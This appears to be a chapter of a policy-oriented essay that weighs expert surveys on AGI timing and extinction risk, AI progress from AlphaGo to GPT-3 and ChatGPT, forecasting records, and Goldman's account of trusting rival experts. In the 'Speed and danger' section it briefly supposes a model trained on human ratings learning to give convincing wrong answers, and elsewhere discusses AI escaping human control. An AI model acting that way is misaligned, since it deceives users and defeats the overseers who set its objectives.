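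Etzioni replied on November 2 that scientists should assess statements about the risk of AI with data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He did not address Dafoe and Russell's objection that his data were about when the fellows expected superintelligence. They were right on this, the main point in dispute, because Etzioni could not learn whether the fellows feared superintelligence by asking when they expected it.

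His poll is still good evidence for the skeptics on timing. Of the fellows who replied, 92.5 percent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. This is closer to the consensus the Council described than Müller and Bostrom's results are, although superintelligence is a more demanding target than AGI. A substantial minority of the fellows chose "never", and they had little reason to worry about losing control of it. An official who read both surveys in October 2016 could reasonably have concluded that superintelligence was distant, but not that experts thought it would be harmless.

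### The survey of conference authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues ran a larger survey the same year. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (about 22 percent) replied. They published the results in May 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Most respondents had no special connection to AGI, so the main complaint about Müller and Bostrom's sample did not apply.

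Grace and her colleagues also set a higher standard for HLMI, which they said would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by about 2026 and a 50 percent chance by about 2061, the date Ord later used in *The Precipice*. Individual forecasts varied enormously. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that several respondents were practically certain HLMI would arrive by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20 percent chance by 2100.

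Respondents also read Russell's summary of his argument about badly specified objectives and judged whether it pointed to an important problem. Eleven percent said it was not a real problem, and 19 percent said it was not an important one. The other 70 percent thought it was at least moderately important, but only 5 percent ranked it among the most important problems in the field. Sixty-three percent considered working on it at the time less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

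Alexander suspected that many researchers had accepted the argument's premises but avoided its conclusion because acting on it would have been a lot of work and made them look strange. A more charitable explanation is that they believed the problem was real but thought nobody could make much progress on it until the relevant systems were closer to existing. The Council had taken a similar position in 2016. The survey was good evidence that many researchers would have agreed, but it came out seven months after the Council's report.

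Later officials could have used the survey. Barbara Comstock told her House hearing in June 2018 that AGI was decades away, which was close to the survey's central forecast. A member of Congress might also have wanted to know that the same forecast gave a 10 percent chance of AGI within eight years.

### Three surveys published in 2022

Grace's survey had a follow-up in 2019, but its results did not appear until June 2022. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. People who had not taken the 2016 survey gave a 50 percent chance by 2060. Among those who had taken it, the date for HLMI seems to have moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2019 survey also had a question about long-run effects similar to Grace's, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, according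 to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). This is the lowest figure from any of the surveys, and skeptics could fairly have cited it. AI Impacts cautions that Zhang and her colleagues changed many of the questions, so much of their data is not directly comparable with the 2016 data.

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. Respondents split almost exactly in half on the importance of AGI, and they also split over whether language models understand language.

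Michael and his colleagues asked the same researchers to predict how the whole group would answer, and some of the predictions were badly wrong. For example, the researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up models could solve real-world problems. Officials who rely on a few researchers to learn what the field thinks, as the Council did in 2016, can therefore get a poor answer even from honest and well-informed people.

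AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey between June 12 and August 3, 2022, with almost identical questions. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 (17 percent) replied, some only in part. The table compares the two surveys using AI Impacts' figures, except for the 2016 answers about Russell's problem, which come from Alexander's summary.

| Result | 2016 | 2022 |
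|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI is 50% likely, combined forecast | 2061 | 2059 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad effect | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad effect | 9% | 14% |
| Respondents who put that probability at 50% or more | 3% | 9% |
| Respondents who thought Russell's problem at least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
| Respondents who thought work on it less valuable than other AI work | 63% | 40% |
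| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |

The median does not show how much respondents disagreed. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 48 percent of respondents in 2022 gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad effect. Another 25 percent gave no chance at all. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

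AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers to three questions about timing, then averaged the curves. The combined date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent, not the answer of a typical respondent.

Researchers became more worried between the two surveys without expecting HLMI much sooner. Their views changed most on the value of working on Russell's problem. In 2016 a clear majority thought other work was more valuable, but by 2022 only a minority did. A government that had put off safety research in 2016 because most researchers considered it premature would have had to reconsider after the 2022 survey, but that survey came too late for any of the official reports from 2016 to 2021.

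### Who did not reply

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused Müller and Bostrom's invitation, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many others declined for the same reason, the surveys exaggerated the field's concern.

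To check whether people who had not replied held different views, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to answer, but only three did. The two who were among the most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than the earlier respondents in that group had. Three answers are too few to settle the matter, as Müller and Bostrom acknowledged.

Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her invitations were vague about the subject and did not mention risk, and her team paid people to take part, so respondents had a reason to answer whether or not they cared about risk. In 2022 she sent invitations under different combinations of names, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she said this was not a careful experiment. Her best evidence comes from a 2023 rerun, in which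 people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. A higher response rate among people already worried about AI therefore cannot explain that figure.

This is a good answer to the charge that activists filled the sample, but a weaker one to Dreyfus, because someone who finds the subject silly can still recognize it from the first few questions and quit the survey. Grace thinks there are few such people, but her evidence is mostly indirect.

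Conclusions about the field from the 2022 survey depend heavily on what the people who didn't respond believed. If they all thought the risk was zero, then at most about 8 percent of the people contacted would have put it at 10 percent or more. If they were all worried, only about 4 percent would have put it at zero. Neither assumption is plausible, but low response rates make it hard to claim any consensus. Rejecting the surveys for this reason removes some of the evidence for concern, but it doesn't show that the field agreed with the skeptics.

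### How wording changed the answers

Grace and her colleagues deliberately asked about the same event in two ways. They asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and others when machines could do this for every occupation. A machine able to do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the dates should be similar. But the combined forecast for a 50 percent chance was about 2061 for tasks and about 2139 for occupations. Respondents also thought AI research would take about 80 years to automate, although it is one of the tasks that the 2061 forecast covers.

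An official who cited 2061 to argue for urgency, or 2139 to argue for waiting, would have been relying on a date that depended on a few words in the survey question. In 2022 AI Impacts published its forecast of 2059 before analyzing the question about occupations, and warned that the date was therefore probably earlier than an overall estimate would be.

Müller and Bostrom's data contain similar inconsistencies. About 18 percent of respondents thought no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only 4 percent thought the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 percent.

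The answers about harm may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace discusses a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to express the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked the usual question. Perhaps AI researchers who wrote "5 percent" meant only that the chance was small.

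Grace replied that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. She added that, as far as she knew, nobody had replicated the effect. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that 5 percent accurately measures what researchers believed. It is safer to conclude only that most respondents were unwilling to rule out a disaster, and not to use the number in a calculation.

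### The questions about extinction

An "extremely bad" effect could include a permanent dictatorship or some other disaster short of extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts added two more specific questions. It asked some respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent.

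Of the 738 respondents, only 149 answered the general question and 162 answered the question about control. The numbers are small because AI Impacts chose at random who would see each question, not because most people skipped the questions, as critics have suggested. The results are therefore less precise but not biased. Grace made the same point about the 2023 survey, in which 95 percent of respondents answered some version of the question about extinction.

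The results are still odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts offered two explanations. Different people answered the two questions, and since most people give round numbers, a few more worried respondents could have moved the median from 5 to 10 percent. People also tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Whichever explanation is right, an official should not have treated 5 and 10 percent as different findings.

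Another limitation of the question about "extremely bad" effects is that respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Someone who answered 5 percent but gave HLMI only a 60 percent chance of ever existing would put the overall risk from it at 3 percent. If that person gave HLMI a 20 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, the risk from machines built in that period would be about 1 percent. Officials who quoted the 5 percent figure without mentioning the assumption would have overstated the danger. The two questions about extinction did not include this assumption, but far fewer people answered them.

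### Pollsters with a view

People worried about superintelligence ran most of the surveys that asked about harm. Müller and Bostrom told invitees that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. AI Impacts had links to MIRI. It thanked the FTX Future Fund for encouraging its 2022 survey, though the fund never paid for it because FTX went bankrupt. Alexander, whose summary of the 2016 survey reached many readers, disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.

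Grace answered the charge that AI Impacts wanted to please its funders. She wrote that money for this work was easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias. But pollsters can influence a survey's results through their choice of questions without trying to please anyone. AI Impacts gave respondents Russell's argument in his own words, without a reply from a skeptic such as Brooks or Mitchell. Some of the 70 percent who thought the problem important in 2016 might have changed their minds after reading such a reply.

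The skeptics' poll was no more neutral. Etzioni had publicly criticized Bostrom's fears, and he used answers about when superintelligence would arrive to draw a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Müller and Bostrom, and later AI Impacts, at least published their questions and anonymized data, so a skeptic could check their work.

A skeptic could also have run a better survey. When AAAI emailed Etzioni's question to its fellows, he could have included one about harm. The government had the means to run such a survey too. The Council praised repeated surveys of expert opinion in 2016, but none of its 23 recommendations was to conduct one.

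### Neither alarm nor dismissal

Researchers had no consensus for dismissing the danger. In 2016 only 30 percent denied that Russell had identified an important problem, and in 2022 only 25 percent put the chance of an extremely bad effect at zero. JASON's claim about what most computer scientists thought was therefore hard to defend after May 2017, at least if machine learning researchers were typical of computer scientists.

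There was no consensus for alarm either. In 2016, about 8 percent of respondents thought work on Russell's problem was more valuable than other AI research, and 3 percent put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 50 percent or more. *Popular Science* was roughly right when it wrote in 2015 that extremely concerned researchers were a very small minority. Even in 2022, only 27 percent thought this work was more valuable, and half of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 5 percent or less.

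The officials who wrote the 2016 White House report had much less survey evidence than their successors. They had Etzioni's dates and the answers of 29 highly cited authors about harm. These were enough to cast doubt on any claim that experts agreed the danger was negligible, but not enough to show how common the worry was. From 2017, officials could have known that most surveyed researchers took Russell's problem seriously and that most also thought it could wait. When the National Security Commission reported in March 2021, Grace's was still the most recent published survey that had asked about danger, and its respondents had answered four years before GPT-3.

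## What AI progress showed, and how well researchers predicted it

The White House's 2016 forecast that AGI was decades away depended partly on a claim about how AI worked. In a footnote, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that each job for narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, which had made it "infeasible" to turn one solution into generally intelligent behavior. Researchers could test that claim against later AI systems, but not with surveys.

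Officials could also have checked the systems that laboratories announced between 2016 and 2022 against the Council's three milestones: broader and less structured tasks, one method replacing several, and transfer learning.

### Go and translation in 2016

The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the pace of improvement in AI since 2010 had "surprised AI experts" and gave image recognition as an example. The best program's error rate on a popular test fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with 5 percent for people.

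Go was a more famous surprise. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat the best players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed about ten years. Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. These are only two people's guesses, and Coulom said he did not like making predictions, but DeepMind's researchers also wrote that experts had thought the feat at least a decade away.

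AlphaGo was still weak evidence that AGI was near. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice against itself millions of times. Most human work can't be practiced this way. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it met none of the Council's milestones. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, came closer to the milestone of one method replacing several, because the same learning procedure mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so skill at one did not help with another.

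As an example of transfer, the Council had imagined a translation model whose skill carried over to new pairs of languages or to poetry in Russian. A month after the White House report, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, described a system that could transfer its skill to new pairs of languages. They trained one network on several pairs and put a marker in front of each sentence to tell it which language to produce. A network trained only to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish could also translate Portuguese into Spanish reasonably well.

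This was real transfer, but only between translation tasks. Johnson and colleagues also found that networks that translated several languages into English did slightly better than specialized ones, but some that translated English into several languages did worse. An official who read the paper in November 2016 could have noted some early progress toward the transfer milestone, but would have had little reason to change a forecast for AGI.

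### GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, showed that such a model could pick up other skills while learning to do this. OpenAI had tried to remove non-English text from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, yet GPT-2 could translate a little between French and English. It was usually far worse than specialized programs. It correctly answered 4 percent of a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

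OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-3, in much the same way but with more than 100 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on dozens of tasks without retraining it for any of them. They described each task in words, usually with some worked examples, and let the model continue the text. GPT-3 got 30 percent of the Google questions right. It scored 71 percent on a set of trivia questions, better than the best specialized system, even though that system could look things up. It could also do three-digit arithmetic, correct grammar and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition.

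These results were the first strong evidence against the Council's footnote, because a single trained network now did many jobs that had each needed a separate program. Specialized programs still beat GPT-3 on most tests, often by a wide margin. But the Council had written that nobody could generalize a narrow solution, and OpenAI had done so across a wide range of text tasks.

GPT-3 also came close to the Council's example of transfer. Its training text was 93 percent English, but after a few examples it translated Romanian into English almost as well as the best specialized system. It was much worse at translating English into Romanian. Brown and colleagues also asked it for a poem in the style of Wallace Stevens and printed four attempts without choosing among them. The results were recognizably poems, though in English rather than Russian.

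Whether this counts as transfer depends on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training text. Brown and colleagues could not say which. They thought the model had clearly learned translation during training, but that it might be learning to use invented words from the examples. A skeptic could therefore reasonably deny that GPT-3 had fully met the milestone in 2020, but could not reasonably deny that it had come much closer than any system in 2016.

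GPT-3 surprised specialists too. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from greater size and more data, and several expected the trend to continue. Officials could read about this progress in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field that Stanford publishes partly for policymakers. The report, published that March, explained that GPT-3 could do tasks from a few examples and that the much smaller GPT-2 mostly could not.

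### What a scaling law predicts

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that language models improve with size along a regular curve. They measured a model by its loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of training text, they found

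*L*(*N*) = (*N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>,

where *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant of about 88 trillion. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which means that it typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 5 percent. A model twice as large would have a loss of 2.85 and give the correct word about 5.8 percent.

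The gains are therefore steady but require large increases in resources. Kaplan and his colleagues found a similar formula for computation with an exponent of 0.05, which implies that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such formulas as local models of the data, not universal theorems, because the slope can differ from one setting to another.

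The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published could have failed for larger models, since the largest model they had trained was only about the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 was much larger, and its loss was close to what the law predicted. This was a much better forecasting record than anyone had for the arrival of AGI.

But the law predicts only how well a model will guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in ability. Nobody could have used the formula to predict that GPT-3 would do arithmetic, or to calculate how low the loss would have to be for AGI, if a text predictor could become AGI at all. This was a problem for the Council's plan to watch for milestones, because an ability might appear in a new model with little warning.

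The curve also had to level off, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at about a trillion parameters, roughly six times the size of GPT-3, though they thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later researchers got a better fit by adding a constant to the formula, so that the loss approaches a floor above zero.

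In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional computation for larger models and relatively little for training on more text. In 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla on more than four times as much text as its earlier model Gopher, and Chinchilla did better although it was only a quarter of the size. More computation still produced better models, but the advice on how to use it had proved wrong.

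### The models of 2022

DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, was the most direct attempt to build one system for many kinds of work. A single network played video games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It was mediocre at much of this. DeepMind had trained it on examples of the tasks, so it was stronger evidence that one network could learn many tasks than that it could apply what it had learned to new ones. By 2022 researchers were using the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, for text, images, speech and robot control.

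AI systems partly met the milestone of handling broader and less structured tasks. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could draft a letter, explain a joke or fix a short program when asked in plain English. But nothing like the Council's housecleaning robot existed. Google's best effort that year was a robot guided by a language model, which completed about three-quarters of requests such as fetching a drink or a sponge in a mock kitchen.

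By the end of 2022, laboratories had largely met the milestone of one method replacing several. They had met the transfer milestone within language, and the milestone on broader tasks only for work done on a screen. This did not mean AGI had arrived, but by the Council's advice it was worth reporting to senior officials.

### The forecasts for MATH and MMLU

People seldom write down what they expect, so their surprise after the event is poor evidence that they forecast badly. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt therefore opened a forecasting contest, which he reviewed in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by June 30, 2022. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of difficult high school mathematics problems on which Steinhardt thought most people would score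 below 50 percent, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high school, college and professional exams.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90 percent likely to contain them. The best MATH score in 2021 had been 6.9 percent, and the forecasters had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even 2025 surprisingly early. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop that progress on MATH had been "much faster than predicted".

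The forecasters' errors need some qualification. The prizes were small, about $20 per participant for each question, and the platform did not always let forecasters enter ranges as wide as they wanted. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range might well have included the MMLU result, but probably not the MATH result. Google published the record MATH score on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the forecast for 2023 was only 21 percent and would still have been badly wrong. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already higher than the score they thought most likely.

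The forecasters were not AI researchers, so their errors do not directly show that researchers were wrong. Steinhardt believed the typical researcher would have done worse, because he had expected slower progress than the forecasters and seemed to expect faster progress than most of his colleagues. He also noted that at least one person had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond existing systems. His evidence is suggestive, but nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts for comparison.

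Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had instead expected progress to be faster than it was. The tests in Steinhardt's contest are probably more relevant to general ability than the average Metaculus question, but there were only four. Experts also seem to have learned from the mistake, since *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that they predicted the following year's scores fairly well. An official in late 2022 could conclude that forecasters had recently underestimated AI on two important tests, but not that they always did.

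### Cars that did not arrive

Self-driving cars are the best evidence that the skeptics were right to distrust impressive demonstrations. In 2016, Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. Elon Musk said the same year that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened, and in October 2022 Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI. Google's sister company Waymo carried passengers without a driver, but only in a few places, such as parts of Phoenix.

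The National Science and Technology Council had explained in 2016 why self-driving cars might be hard to build. Nobody can describe good driving in a short list of rules, since a skilled driver sometimes crosses a double yellow line to avoid an accident. American drivers were also very reliable, with about one death for every 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident from road tests alone that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. Rare situations matter a great deal at that standard, and the examples a program learns from may not include them.

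A text program can be useful long before it is as reliable as a self-driving car must be, because a person can throw away a bad answer. The delay in self-driving cars is therefore good evidence that AI would take longer to replace workers in dangerous jobs than its promoters said. It is also some evidence that AGI would be late, since an AGI would need to be able to drive. It is weaker evidence on whether a company could build a system that was very capable most of the time and unreliable the rest, and such a system might still be dangerous.

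### Brittle systems and doubtful scores

The programs that set records also failed in ways that no person would. The National Science and Technology Council noted in 2016 that researchers could make images that looked like random noise to people but that programs identified with high confidence as particular objects. This kind of weakness persisted six years later, when the test with altered images was the only one in Steinhardt's contest on which progress fell short of the forecast.

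GPT-3 also had strange gaps in its abilities. Brown and colleagues reported that it struggled with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge. It could unscramble about 40 percent of the words in one set of anagrams but fewer than 1 percent of words spelled backward. On a test of whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, it did about as well as random guessing. It sometimes repeated or contradicted itself in longer passages.

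Language models also stated falsehoods fluently. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at reproducing what people commonly write. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days because it invented facts and references.

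The most serious objection was that test scores did not measure general ability. In 2020 Etzioni listed several signs that he would accept as warnings of AGI, including success on limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a person knows at once that "it" means the trophy. A few months later GPT-3 scored 89 percent on the standard set, close to human performance. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the 273 schemas in its training text, in a different format. They estimated that this raised the score only slightly, but on a harder set of similar schemas GPT-3 scored 78 percent and people scored 94. Etzioni's other signs, which included fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, had not appeared by the end of 2022.

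In 2019 the Google engineer François Chollet made the objection more general. He argued that a developer can get a high score on almost any fixed task with enough training data, and that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. He designed a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that a person can usually work out from a few examples. In a 2020 contest the best program solved about a fifth of them. GPT-3 also needed far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged.

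Chollet was right that the scores missed something, and officials should not have taken 50 percent on MATH to mean that a system was halfway to being a mathematician. But his objection doesn't explain why the skeptics underestimated the scores themselves. If high scores were easy to achieve and meaningless, experts should have predicted them. The objection also matters less for some policies than for others, because a system that has only learned from huge amounts of data, and would fail Chollet's puzzles, can still write software or persuade voters.

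### Speed and danger

These results bear mainly on when highly capable AI will arrive, not on whether it would escape human control or do harm. Suppose an official in 2016 gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 percent chance of causing disaster if it did, for an overall risk of 0.5 percent. If the official tripled the estimated chance of arrival after seeing GPT-3, the overall risk would rise to 1.5 percent, even if the official thought AGI no more dangerous than before.

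GPT-3 even gave some reason to lower that opinion, because Russell's argument was about systems that plan toward a goal, and GPT-3 only continued text. It had no task that a shutdown would interrupt. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues discussed misuse, bias and energy use as their main concerns about such models, and did not list loss of control among them.

This reassurance was temporary, though. The same paper suggested that useful assistants might be better understood as acting toward goals than as making predictions, and proposed training them with rewards or with objectives learned from people. OpenAI used people's ratings as a reward to train ChatGPT, so the problem of a badly specified objective applied directly to it. For example, if people give high ratings to answers that sound right, the model may learn to give convincing wrong answers.

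Faster progress also left less time to prepare for any danger. The poor result on altered images suggested that reliability was not improving as fast as ability, although one test is weak evidence for this.

### When confidence should have fallen

By October 2016, officials had reason to widen their forecasts but little reason to abandon them. AlphaGo and image recognition had shown that experts could be wrong by several years about a narrow task. The National Science and Technology Council consulted leading researchers, who expected rapid progress to continue but still saw "no clear path toward General AI". On this evidence, the Council reasonably believed that AGI was probably decades away, though calling it "very unlikely" within 20 years was more confident than the forecasting record justified. GPT-2 changed little in 2019 for people outside the field because its results were so poor.

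Mid-2020 is the best date for a substantial change in officials' views. By then, GPT-3 had undermined the Council's main technical reason for thinking AGI was distant, and the scaling law gave a reason to expect that more spending alone would produce better models. How much an official should have changed their mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose they had given a 1 in 4 chance to the idea that larger networks could lead to general ability without a fundamentally new method, and considered GPT-3's results three times as likely if that idea was true as if it was false. By Bayes' rule, the chance would rise to 1 in 2. With these numbers, which are only illustrative, an official could take GPT-3 very seriously and still think the skeptics as likely as not to be right. The National Security Commission had about ten months to consider this evidence before it reported in March 2021.

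The evidence was considerably stronger by the end of 2022, because forecasters had made their predictions in advance and had greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence in that summer's survey of researchers was still 2059, almost the same as in 2016, but most of those researchers answered before or shortly after the MATH result, and all of them answered before ChatGPT. That December, an official could still defend a central estimate of several decades, but could no longer defend ruling out a much earlier arrival on the grounds that narrow systems do not generalize.

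## What a non-expert should believe when experts disagree

Officials could read GPT-3's test scores, but few of them could judge for themselves whether a larger network would become generally intelligent or escape human control. They had to decide how far to believe Brooks, who thought such fears were mistaken, and Russell, who thought they were sound. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between rival experts. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson may still have evidence that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He discussed five possible sources: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

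### Judging the arguments

A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, but can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes and he never answers hers, Goldman counts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more about the question. Goldman gives much less weight to quick and fluent answers, because coaching can make a witness sound better informed than he is.

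An official with no training in machine learning could have noticed that skeptics did well by this standard on existing systems but worse on the long-term danger. Brooks and Mitchell explained in detail what the programs of the day could not do, and Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat. On the long-term danger, Etzioni never answered the main objection to his poll, and Brooks and Searle argued that machines would not become hostile, though Russell's argument did not depend on hostility. Mitchell did address Russell's argument and reached a cautious conclusion.

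Unanswered arguments are weaker evidence here than in a courtroom, because busy researchers may ignore arguments they consider silly. Russell's side also had a gap in its case, since nobody could show in 2016 that the most capable future systems would plan toward goals.

### Counting experts

Officials could also ask which side had more experts. Goldman warns that a large number of believers may be weak evidence, and gives the example of a guru whose followers accept whatever he believes.

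He makes the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose an official gives a claim a 1 in 4 chance of being true, then learns that an expert believes it. If the expert is twice as likely to believe the claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3, and the official should now give it a 40 percent chance. A second expert who is just as reliable and has worked from her own evidence doubles the odds again, which raises the chance to about 57 percent. In general, a second expert *Y* who agrees with a first expert *X* multiplies the odds by

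*P*(*Y* believes it, given that *X* does and it is true) / *P*(*Y* believes it, given that *X* does and it is false).

If *Y* always copies *X*, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change. The odds also stay the same if *Y* copies *X* only 80 percent of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when *X* is wrong. *Y* adds evidence only if he might have caught *X*'s mistake, by doing his own research or by checking *X*'s reasoning.

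This is why the two overlapping panels of skeptics did not count as two full votes, and neither did Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, shortly before he gave some of his best-known warnings, so an official who had already considered Bostrom's argument should not have given Musk's warnings much extra weight. The surveys were better evidence because they reached hundreds of researchers at many institutions. But people in the same field read the same papers and listen to the same leaders, and Goldman thinks this kind of dependence is very common.

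In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to be careful with the principle is that the calculation takes the first expert's reliability as known. An official may not know it, and a competent person's decision to follow that expert is some evidence that the expert is worth following. If many good researchers took their opinion of superintelligence from Brooks, their trust in him is some evidence for that opinion, but weaker evidence than if they had reached it by examining Russell's argument themselves.

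### Credentials, interests and track records

Officials could not choose between the two sides by comparing credentials. Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory, and Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Bostrom was a philosopher, so an official might reasonably have given his opinion of neural networks less weight. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement by other experts, who certify that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Universities could certify that a person understood machine learning, but nobody had a comparable way to certify knowledge of what superintelligent machines would do.

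Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An official in 2016 had similar reason to be cautious about the "private-sector expert community", since companies that sell AI have an interest in avoiding regulation. But the people who worried about AI had interests too. Bostrom had a book to sell, and Russell had just opened a research center at Berkeley with philanthropic money for work on the problem.

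Goldman also warns of biases that affect a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. This would lead AI researchers to overstate how fast they were progressing and understate how dangerous the results might be. Statements against these interests, such as Mitchell's doubts about progress and McAllester's warning about his own field, deserve some extra trust.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to believe. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can check whether an astronomer was right. An expert who passes many such tests probably knows something that others don't.

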